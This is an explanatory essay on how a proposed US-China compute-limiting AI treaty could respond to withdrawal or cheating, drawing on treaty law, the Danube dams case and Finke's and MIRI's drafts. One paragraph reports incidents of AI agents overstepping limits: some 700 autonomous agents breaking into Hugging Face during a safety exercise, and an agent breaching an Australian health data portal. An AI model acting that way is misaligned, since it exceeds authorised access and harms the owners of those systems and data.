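# How an AI compute agreement could respond if a major state withdraws or cheats

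## What a compute agreement would limit and how a major state could break it

A compute agreement is a proposed treaty under which states would limit the computing power (compute) that anyone on their territory may use to train AI systems. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted versions, mainly out of fear that AI systems far more capable than people would escape human control. They focus mainly on the United States and China, which lead the field. If a powerful party left the agreement or secretly broke it, the other parties would need a procedure for responding, such as a formal review, a suspension of obligations or the termination of the treaty.

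### The ceiling on training runs

Developers train a large AI system by running data through it on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that works mainly by controlling those chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that software is hard to monitor, whereas the hardware depends on a few companies: the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC needs machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can supply. Inspectors can also count the chips in a building, while finding one copy of a program doesn't tell them how many others exist.

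A compute ceiling limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a computer can perform in a training run. That total is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. If the ceiling were 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would exceed it. MIRI identifies GPT-4 as the first model past that mark and estimates that about 30 models had passed it by 2025. A group of universities could stay below the ceiling by training a model on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible rate in practice, the run would use about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling. MIRI's much stricter draft would start to prohibit training at roughly that point.

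Because the ceiling applies to total computation, a state could reach it with fewer chips by running them for longer. The same 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 290 days, and 10,000 chips would take about 29. A state cheating with few chips would therefore have to evade inspectors for much longer than a state with many.

A ceiling would slow AI development but not stop it. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that better training data and algorithms would keep improving models trained under the limit. MIRI would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms and have a technical body update the thresholds as the field advances. Finke also treats the ceiling as adjustable, but has the parties raise it in steps once agreed conditions are met. Raising it far enough would effectively end the agreement.

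### Five forms of defection

Defection here means any way a party stops keeping the agreement. It can be open or secret, and some of it is lawful. In the hypothetical agreement used for examples, the United States, China and forty other states have accepted a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, each reports its chips and data centres to a common inspectorate, and any party may leave on six months' notice.

A state withdraws when it leaves by the procedure set out in the treaty. Suppose China gives notice on 1 January, explaining that a country outside the agreement is building a data centre able to train at the limit. Chinese laboratories stay below the limit until the end of June, and in July one of them starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. China has broken no rule, and the other parties have had six months to prepare. China's reason in this example comes from Finke, who treats an outsider catching up as a representative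 case in which a party would want to leave.

In a repudiation, the state leaves without using a withdrawal clause, either because the treaty has none or because the state will not wait. For example, an American president might announce that the ceiling no longer binds the United States, and the first run above the ceiling might begin the same week. As with withdrawal, everyone knows what has happened, but the other parties get no notice period and have a legal grievance.

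A state that suspends the agreement stops performing some or all of its obligations for a time but remains a party. Suppose China accuses an inspector of spying and declares that for the next year it will admit no inspectors and report no chip counts, but that its laboratories will still respect the ceiling. That may well be true, but the other parties would have lost their best means of checking.

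Covert violation is a breach by a state that still claims to comply. Suppose the United States declares each month that a data centre with 20,000 H100 chips is serving chatbots to customers, but for two months the chips train a new model instead. At the rate assumed above, that training uses about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the ceiling. The other parties get no warning until an inspector, an intelligence service or a whistleblower finds evidence of the breach.

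Gradual erosion is harder to identify, because a state can defend each step as lawful. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the limit. Three months later it trains the same model with the same amount of compute again and calls this a new run. Another company rents chips in a country that never joined the agreement. The government defends both practices as lawful, and American companies soon copy them. After two years, nobody has admitted a breach, but the limit restrains hardly anyone. Drafters can close some of these gaps in advance, but only the ones they foresee. MIRI's text, for example, has a separate limit for post-training, the further training that a finished model receives.

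Existing US export controls have had a similar gap. They restrict the sale of the best US AI chips to China, but Chinese firms could rent computing power in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict that access too, according to the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The United States could amend its own controls alone, but under a treaty, the state that benefits from a gap would have a say in whether to close it.

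The five forms can overlap. A government that fears its cheating will be discovered may give notice of withdrawal before it is accused, and a suspension that a state keeps renewing becomes, in effect, a withdrawal.

### Why a major state is a special case

If one of the forty smaller parties left the imagined agreement, the others could continue without it. They could refuse to sell chips to the departing state, and its laboratories would start far behind. Little of this would be true if the United States or China left.

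If either the United States or China left, the treaty could lose its purpose. Finke assumes, from recent trends, that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that other states are much further back. With so small a gap, China would be holding itself back if it kept to the ceiling after an American exit, while the one country ahead of it trained without limit. The United States would face a milder version of the same choice if China left, because its lead would begin to shrink if it kept to the ceiling. MIRI's draft starts as an agreement between these two states, with others to join later, so an early withdrawal by either would leave the treaty with only one party.

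A major state is also likely to sit on the body that judges whether it has complied. MIRI's draft treaty would give authority to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, that decides by unanimous consensus. The Council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and confirms violations. Read literally, the rule lets a member accused of a violation block the finding against it. The reason for this arrangement is that neither government is likely to sign a treaty under which the other could find it in violation. The draft partly makes up for the veto by allowing parties to respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence without waiting for the Council to agree.

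A chip embargo hurts a state that must buy its chips much more than one that makes its own or already has a large stock. At the rate used above, a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents (chips of any type with the combined computing power of 100,000 H100s) could pass a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. The breakout time, which is the time a state needs to gain the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent, could be longer, because that capability may require a far larger run and a good deal of research. Even so, a cut in new supplies would achieve little in the first weeks. China's position is less certain than America's. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, as AsiaOne reported, that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply, and that it was "probably many years behind". The low orders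 are consistent with a country that wants to be out of reach of an embargo, but Bessent's estimate of the lag deserves some caution because he was defending his own government's chip policy.

Finke concludes that, unless the parties build a way to switch off one another's AI infrastructure, the great powers would face only minor material pressure to comply, and their main reason to do so would be to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation matters more if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with one another, which he considers uncertain.

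### Breaches by governments and breaches by companies

Private companies do most of the training that a ceiling would limit, at least in the United States, so a company, rather than the government, could carry out a training run above the limit. Under MIRI's draft, each party therefore promises not to conduct prohibited training or permit it within its jurisdiction, and must create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the rules.

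Suppose that an American company secretly trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the US government finds the run, stops it and tells the other parties, the company has broken American law but the United States has complied with the agreement. If officials learn of the run and do nothing, the United States is in breach. If the government ordered the run and let the company take the blame, it was in breach from the first day. China might be unable to tell these cases apart for weeks, because in each it might see only a data centre drawing more power than its declared work would need. It would probably learn more from how the US government responds to questions about the run than from the run itself.

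Companies can cause international incidents that no government ordered. The US-funded broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) described two cases from 2026. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could warn each other of such incidents, each would need a domestic system requiring its AI companies to report them. A compute agreement would need the same kind of system for training runs, because a government that doesn't know what its companies are doing can't promise much on their behalf.

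### Where US-China diplomacy stands in December 2026

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. None of this limits compute.

Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led a first dialogue on AI in the United States in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Later that month Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington, and both sides announced a standing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American and Chinese passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) match closely, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Both passages provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions chips or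 training runs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought even these results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

American aims for the next meeting were just as modest. On 11 November, Bessent said he hoped to build the channel for risk warnings and compare standards for testing models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网).

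Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to an account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even a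 firm version of the agreement would govern only who decides on the use of force, so a state could comply fully and still train models of any size.

Trump's remarks on regulation that week were mixed. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. Afterwards he told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026). The chip restrictions of 16 November were the only new limit on compute that month. One side had imposed them on the other, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

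A second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. Public reporting up to early December does not show whether it took place. Relations have otherwise stayed fairly calm. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described military talks in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

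Chinese specialists gave little encouragement to a ceiling on training runs in the first days of December. At a forum in Hong Kong, they rejected the calls to slow AI development that the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had published on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, argued for restricting systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, but not AI development in general, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. A ceiling on training runs would restrict development in general. Gao and his colleagues do not speak for the government, however, and they favoured cooperation with the United States on safety.

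## What treaty law allows when a party breaks or leaves a treaty

If a compute agreement had no provisions on withdrawal or cheating, general treaty law would apply. Most of that law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties. Part V of the convention contains the rules on withdrawal, suspension and termination, most of which drafters can replace with their own.

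China has joined the Convention, according to doc.surf's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an online encyclopedia entry. The United States signed in April 1970, but the Senate has never consented to ratification. Much of the Convention would still apply to the United States as custom, which consists of rules that states follow because they regard them as law, even if they haven't joined a treaty containing them. The State Department accepts that many of the provisions have this status, in a statement reproduced by Open Casebook, a site for law-school course books. Secretary of State William Rogers had already called the Convention the "authoritative guide" to treaty law in a report to President Nixon, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). Neither statement covers every paragraph, so an American government could still dispute details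 such as waiting periods.

### Withdrawal, suspension and termination

Withdrawal ends only the departing state's obligations, while termination ends those of every party. Withdrawal from a treaty between two states therefore amounts to termination. Suspension leaves the treaty in force and may apply to all parties or only some. None of these steps cancels rights or liabilities that already exist. If China broke the ceiling in March and withdrew in April, the other parties would keep their claims over the March breach.

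If no party has broken the treaty, Article 54 lets a state withdraw either by following the treaty's own exit procedure or by obtaining the consent of all the other parties. Article 57 allows suspension in the same two ways. Under Article 44, a state that withdraws must normally leave the whole treaty, so it can't drop the inspections and keep the rest. The one-year halt to inspections imagined earlier would therefore be unlawful if the treaty didn't provide for it and the other parties objected, even if Chinese laboratories stayed within the ceiling throughout.

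If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars a party from leaving unless it can show that the negotiators meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party that leaves on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

It is unclear how this rule would apply to a compute agreement. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text from which diplomats negotiated the Convention, gives peace treaties and border treaties as examples of treaties whose parties could not have meant to allow withdrawal. A compute agreement is more like an arms treaty. Arms treaties often have an exit clause, so if a compute agreement had none, China could argue that the drafters left it out to prevent withdrawal. The United States could reply that no great power would give up its right to leave a security agreement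 without saying so.

Votes on an exit clause don't always show whether negotiators meant to allow withdrawal. The Commission described a conference on the law of the sea where delegates rejected an exit clause by 32 votes to 12, with 23 abstentions. Some delegates thought withdrawal was inconsistent with that kind of treaty, while others thought states had a right to withdraw even without the clause.

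Even a state that won this argument would have to wait a year, longer than the seven-month lead Finke assumes American models have over Chinese ones. To act sooner, a state would need to show that another party had broken the treaty.

### What the other parties may do after a breach

Suppose inspectors find that a Chinese government laboratory has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the ceiling, and China admits it. Article 60 applies only to a material breach, so the other parties must first show that the run was one. Paragraph 3 defines a material breach as a repudiation with no basis in the Convention or a violation of a rule essential to the treaty's purpose. The ceiling is essential to a compute agreement, so the run would be a material breach.

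The law is less clear about smaller violations. The International Law Commission chose the word "material" over "fundamental" because a supporting rule may have been a large part of a state's reason for joining. A refusal to admit inspectors could therefore be a material breach, even if nobody had trained a model. The definition depends on the importance of the provision and doesn't mention the size of the violation. But the Commission agreed unanimously that the breach must be serious, and lawyers still disagree about slight violations of essential rules. They would probably disagree about a training run that exceeded the compute ceiling by 5 per cent.

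What the others may do next depends on how many parties there are. In the larger agreement imagined earlier, which has 42 parties including China and the United States, the options under Article 60 are more complicated than in a treaty between those two alone:

| Treaty and paragraph | Who may act against China | What they may do | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China treaty, paragraph 1 | The United States | Terminate the treaty, or suspend all or part of it | None |
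| 42 parties, paragraph 2(a) | The other 41 parties together | Terminate the treaty, or suspend all or part of it, either towards China or for everyone | All 41 |
| 42 parties, paragraph 2(b) | A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend all or part of the treaty between itself and China | None |
| 42 parties, paragraph 2(c) | Any party except China | Suspend all or part of the treaty for itself, towards everyone | None, if the treaty is of the right kind |

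If the treaty has only two parties, the United States can choose which parts of it to suspend. For example, it could suspend the ceiling but keep the exchange of chip counts, and so keep monitoring Chinese data centres while American laboratories trained larger models. China might refuse to continue on those terms.

If China broke a treaty with 42 parties, all 41 others would have to agree to terminate it, so the United States could not end it alone, however serious the breach. China would have no vote, unlike an accused member of the Executive Council in MIRI's draft, but a single friendly state among the 41 could block termination.

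Paragraph 2(b) would probably help little. As China's closest competitor, the United States could claim that the run specially affected it, and could then stop sending China its chip reports. But it couldn't lift the ceiling towards China alone, because if an American company trained a model above the ceiling in Texas, the United States would also break its promise to Japan and the other parties.

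Paragraph 2(c) allows any party to suspend the treaty for itself, without first getting the others' agreement, if the treaty is "of such a character" that one party's material breach radically changes every party's position. The International Law Commission gave disarmament treaties as its example, because one party's breach tends to undermine the arrangement for everyone. A party that kept its promises to the law-abiding members could not protect itself from a violator that was arming.

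A compute ceiling seems to fit this description. Each party holds its laboratories back on the understanding that the others are doing the same, and no party can lift its limits towards one state while keeping them towards the rest. The condition that is harder to meet is that the breach must change the position of every party. If the treaty's purpose is to stop anyone building an AI system that could escape human control, a dangerous training run in China threatens a country with no AI industry as much as the United States. If the purpose is to keep the two leading powers level, China could argue that its run had hardly changed the position of a country with no AI industry, and that paragraph 2(c) therefore didn't apply to the treaty. Drafters could avoid most of this dispute by stating the purpose in the text.

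China could also argue that one more model above 10²⁵ FLOP would pose little danger, because dozens had already passed that threshold before the treaty began. This argument seems weaker, because the test concerns the character of the treaty rather than the harm from one training run.

If the United States used paragraph 2(c), its laboratories could lawfully train above the ceiling, and the other 40 law-abiding parties could each suspend the treaty in the same way. If they all did, the agreement would restrain nobody but would still exist in law. Article 60 sets no time limit on such a suspension, but it would be easier to resume the treaty because the parties would not have to negotiate and ratify a new one.

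### Who decides that a breach occurred

China would probably deny the run or blame a company. The International Law Commission agreed that even a very serious breach doesn't end a treaty automatically, and that a state can't end one just by alleging a violation. The state may only "invoke" the breach as a ground for ending the treaty, which starts a procedure.

Under Article 65, the United States would notify the other parties in writing of what it proposed to do and why, then normally wait at least three months. If nobody objected, it could go ahead. The wait may be shorter in cases of "special urgency", which the United States would surely claim. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, so China could finish three more during a three-month wait. The notice could also be useful, because the United States could revoke it at any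 time before it took effect and might do so if China stopped training and admitted inspectors.

If China objected, the two governments would have to seek a solution through negotiation, mediation or another peaceful means of their choice. If they found none within twelve months, Article 66 would let either government take a dispute about breach to a conciliation commission. The commission's findings are not binding, according to Rogers's report in the U.S. Senate document. The United States is not a party to the Convention, so it would probably have no duty to take part.

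American negotiators fought for this procedure in the 1960s. According to Rogers, the International Law Commission's earlier draft left open whether a state could terminate a treaty when talks failed, and the United States refused to accept a convention without some impartial way of settling disputes. The Commission had considered giving the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction, but several members thought governments would not accept it. If talks reached a deadlock, the Commission expected each government to judge the situation for itself and act in good faith, and conciliation adds little to that when the parties are two nuclear powers.

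Delay also carries a legal risk. Under Article 45, a state that knows about a breach and carries on as if the treaty were working normally may lose the right to invoke the breach. If American intelligence learned of the Chinese run and the government kept quiet for a year to protect its source, China could later argue that the United States had accepted the situation.

### How strictly the International Court reads these grounds

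The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, applied these rules in its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build and run dams and locks on the Danube together. Hungary stopped work on part of the project in 1989 and later abandoned its share, citing danger to drinking water and wildlife. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia started building a substitute on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later, and in October Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river. The Court held that both states had broken the treaty but that the treaty remained in force.

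Hungary had argued that the substitute dam was a material breach. The Court held that building it was only preparation, which Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned, and that the breach came when Czechoslovakia diverted the water. That was five months after Hungary's notice, so the termination was "premature". By the same reasoning, if a treaty only capped the size of training runs, China could build a huge data centre, fill it with chips and start a run without violating the treaty until the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Hungary could watch the works on the Danube for eleven months before the diversion, but a state with a large stock of chips could pass the cap within days of starting to train.

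The International Court of Justice also found that Hungary could not have relied on the diversion to end the treaty even if it had waited, because Czechoslovakia had built the substitute in response to Hungary unlawfully stopping work. If the United States expelled the inspectors and China then trained above the ceiling in response, an American claim of material breach might fail for the same reason. The court also held that the treaty remained in force even though both sides had broken it.

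Hungary also argued that circumstances had changed. Under Article 62, a state may leave a treaty if there is a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary cited the end of communism, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge. The Court rejected all three arguments and said the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases. It noted that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had clauses for adapting to it.

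That reasoning is a problem for Finke's suggestion that Article 62 might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. Such a state could certainly undermine the reason for joining. But Finke and MIRI have both discussed how an agreement should deal with outsiders or technical change, and negotiators who had read them could hardly say later that these developments had surprised them. Clauses for updating the ceiling would weaken the plea further, since the parties could adjust without leaving. In the International Law Commission's view, a new president's change of policy would not normally qualify either. The Commission saw the rule mainly as a way to bring an unwilling partner to negotiate.

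The judgment may overstate how strictly the Court would hold states to a compute agreement. The 1977 treaty set up a lasting joint investment on which both states had spent heavily, and the Court stressed this when it refused to release them. It might be more willing to release a state from a security treaty that had stopped protecting it. But it might never hear such a case, because the Danube case came before it only by special agreement between the two states.

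### Suspicion and fear of a future breach

Suppose American intelligence sees a Chinese data centre drawing twice the power its declared work should need, and officials believe a prohibited run is under way but can't prove it. Article 60 gives them little basis for responding, because it requires a breach that has already happened. If China publicly announced that the ceiling no longer bound it, that would be a repudiation, which the United States could invoke before any run began, but a secret plan to cheat doesn't count as one.

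If the treaty requires China to admit inspectors or explain unusual power use, refusing to do so is itself a breach. The United States would probably do better to invoke that refusal, because it would then need to show only that the inspection rule was essential. If the treaty sets a ceiling but imposes no duty to answer questions, the United States does not have this option.

American lawyers might also argue necessity, but it does not fit this situation well. A state can plead necessity when it breaks a treaty to avert a grave and imminent danger. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea in the Danube case because the environmental damage was uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with it. Even a successful plea excuses the state only while the emergency lasts, after which it must comply again.

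The United States could also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make a violator comply. These, too, must respond to a wrong that has already occurred, and their effects must be proportionate to the injury. The Court found Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube disproportionate, so it did not rule on whether the diversion met a further condition, that a countermeasure be reversible. An American training run above the ceiling might not meet that condition, because the researchers would keep the knowledge they gained even if the government deleted the finished model.

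These rules are strict so that states cannot easily use an alleged violation as a pretext for ending a treaty, which the International Law Commission observed they had often done. If suspicion alone were enough, a government that had fallen behind in AI could leave the agreement by pointing to any unexplained electricity use by another party.

Drafters who find the general rules too slow, or the required proof too difficult, can write their own trigger. Article 60 allows special provisions on breach, and Articles 54 and 57 allow parties to leave or suspend a treaty under its own terms. A compute agreement could, for example, permit a short suspension if a party failed to account for a suspicious site within thirty days, without proof of a prohibited run. Some nuclear treaties go further and let a state withdraw because of "extraordinary events" that it describes in its notice. A trigger that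 would end a whole agreement has less precedent. Finke found none in the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed.

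## The case for a right to leave and fixed dates for review

A compute agreement could include an exit clause and a date on which it ends unless the parties renew it. Finke recommends both. His agreement would last five years, and a party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events gave it a reason. Supporters can argue that states sign more readily if they can leave, that an open exit is less dangerous than secret cheating, and that a fixed end date forces the parties to review the agreement.

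### Why a way out might strengthen the agreement

A government that signs a compute agreement has to guess how dangerous AI will become, how much economic growth it will give up and whether its rivals will comply. A right to leave limits the harm from a wrong guess. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), a paper on treaties that have struggled to attract members, describes the exit clause as insurance in case other members leave or circumstances change. It cites *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) to argue that clauses with fairly long notice periods should help most, because they stop other members from leaving suddenly to exploit those that stay.

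Governments like such terms. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical one runs for a limited time. The book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that the average treaty in the sample also has a withdrawal clause. States that fear uncertain outcomes usually keep a way to renegotiate or leave. But these findings don't show that any government would have refused to sign without an exit.

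The argument for a right to leave may be stronger for AI than for most subjects. Finke expects governments to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than in other fields, so they will want a plausible way to leave. China has a further reason to want one if it expects to catch up in chips, because it would then give up more each year by staying under the ceiling, and a treaty that was hard to leave would look like a bad deal.

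An exit clause might also reduce cheating. Laurence Helfer, whose article *Exiting Treaties* examines when and why states leave treaties, defines exit clauses as a "lawful, public mechanism" that needs no consent from other states, in a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005). Suppose Chinese leaders decide in the third year that the ceiling is too great a burden. With an exit clause, they can give notice, and inspectors can keep visiting Chinese data centres until the notice expires. Without one, China must argue that Article 56 lets it leave and then wait a year, and a secret training run may look easier. Finke similarly argues that a state that keeps too little sovereignty is more likely to violate the agreement, especially if nobody can switch off its chips.

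This works for a state that mainly wants to be free of the limit. A state that wants a lead over its rivals would prefer to cheat, however easy it was to leave, because its rivals can lift their own limits if it leaves openly but will go on holding back if nobody notices the cheating. It might give notice only when it expected inspectors to catch it.

With a fixed review date, no government has to ask for talks in order to reconsider the agreement. Without one, the others may take such a request as a first step towards leaving. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) avoided this by requiring a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should continue. In 1995 the parties made it permanent, so a fixed date need not weaken an agreement.

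### Finke's criteria and his recommendation

Finke surveyed nine treaties on arms, climate and the ozone layer. None included a goal that would end the treaty once the parties reached it, so he drew up his own conditions for relaxing a compute limit.

He judges seven types of condition by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it holds only when the risk has really fallen, even though AI companies will try to satisfy it on paper. It is verifiable if all parties can tell whether it holds. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind still has a way out, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used it successfully. Finke gives these grades:

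| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
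| Progress in preparing for AI's risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of the conditions would be easy to manipulate. Anyone who wanted to keep the ceiling could stage AI incidents, and if the global project required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the ceiling in place by staying out.

Finke treats accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades are his own judgement, and his recommendation doesn't follow directly from them, since the time limit and the withdrawal clause both score low on accuracy. The scheme makes more sense as a combination, in which the time limit forces a decision, the withdrawal clause preserves sovereignty, and the conditions for relaxing the ceiling are supposed to provide the accuracy.

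A new organisation would propose those conditions during the five years. They would have to cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic changes in society and AI systems that escape control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states mainly to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Because AI develops much faster, he would impose the limit at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting it.

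Five years may not be enough to agree on the conditions. One possible condition is that a capable AI system must produce no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it. Finke cites a safety system that seemed close to meeting this standard. In about 3,000 hours of attacks, no tester got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

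Finke's ranking assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they were less afraid, sovereignty would matter more to them. Nothing that Trump or Xi said in November suggests fear on that scale, so an exit clause may matter more for getting their signatures than the ranking implies.

### How data-centre construction leads to four months

The four-month notice period is based on the case of a country outside the agreement that starts building a data centre able to train models at the limit. In Finke's version, NATO's members and China have signed the agreement, and they need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead of that country.

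He assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a leading training run today. To estimate how quickly the outsider could build such a site, he uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. He reports that the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but that one developer completed a leading facility in about four. If a signatory gave notice on the day construction began, a four-month notice period would end just as the fastest builder finished. With a longer notice period, the signatory could still be bound by the limit while the outsider trained.

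The result depends heavily on the ceiling. Under the 10²⁵ FLOP limit used in earlier examples, the outsider would need only 10,000 H100 chips and about a month of training. It could put those chips in a much smaller building, perhaps one it already owned, so the signatories might not see any construction to warn them. Finke accepts that the time could shrink if the smallest restricted data centre became easier to build. He also assumes that the signatories can neither prevent nor predict the outsider's growth. If they tracked chip sales well, they could see the danger before construction started and allow a longer notice period.

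Finke checks his figure of four months against the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. It is at the 28th percentile, so by his count roughly 24 of the agreements had a notice period that short or shorter. Four months is therefore fairly short but not unusual, though this doesn't show that it is right for an AI agreement.

The arms treaties in Finke's survey are a closer comparison. Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, as do the Biological Weapons Convention and New START, the recently expired US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Four months is slightly longer than these treaties require. Finke's appendix wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but this doesn't affect his calculation, which is based on construction times.

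### When the state that leaves is a signatory

The United States and China already have large data centres. Either could defect without building anything, so construction time would not protect the other signatories.

Suppose China spends a year stockpiling chips and testing its software on small runs, all below the ceiling. It gives notice on 1 January, and on 1 May it starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents that lasts until the end of the month. The United States would have to give notice too, because otherwise it would still be bound by its promise to the other 40 parties. If it gave notice in the first week of January, its laboratories could start their own run in the first week of May. The notice period would remove most of the surprise. It might also destroy the agreement, since every party with serious AI laboratories would have the same reason to give notice immediately.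 They could still change their minds before May, as North Korea did in 1993 after giving notice under the NPT.

The notice period is much less useful if China has already trained the model in secret. Unless the United States can prove the breach, it must stay under the ceiling for four months, while China has its model and may keep cheating. As a rough illustration, Finke estimates that the United States leads by seven months. If American progress stopped during the notice period while China advanced at its usual pace, that lead would shrink to about three months. If the United States cheated and China stood still, China would fall 11 months behind.

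More inspections during the notice period would reduce this danger. A treaty could, for example, give inspectors access to every large data centre in the departing state from the day it gave notice. Such a rule would work only if the departing state let the inspectors in, and Finke's recommendation does not include one.

The two dangers also call for different notice periods. A party that needs to respond to an outsider wants a short one, such as Finke's four months. When a major state leaves, the remaining parties want it to wait as long as possible, and MIRI's draft gives more weight to that delay by setting the period at twelve months.

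The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how a long wait before withdrawal can work. Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. The exit took effect only in November 2020 and lasted 107 days before a new president rejoined (Huikuri 2023). A four-month notice period would rarely outlast the government that wanted to leave. But the Paris Agreement lets each state choose its own emissions target, so staying in it demanded little of the Trump administration. A president who thought a compute ceiling was letting China overtake the United States might not wait three years.

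Drafters could use both notice periods, a short one for a party facing an outsider and a long one for any other exit. They would need someone to decide which applied. Finke's clause requires extraordinary events, but he doesn't say who would judge whether events qualify. He notes that many states reject North Korea's later withdrawal from the NPT, but his paper doesn't cover how to handle disputed withdrawals.

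He would also recommend an exit clause only if some outsider had a realistic chance of developing leading AI. He thinks every state able to host such development would probably sign eventually, and he includes outsiders only as a more pessimistic case. So in the scenario he considers likely, his agreement would have no exit clause, and a major state that wanted to leave would have no permitted way to do so, which he says encourages cheating.

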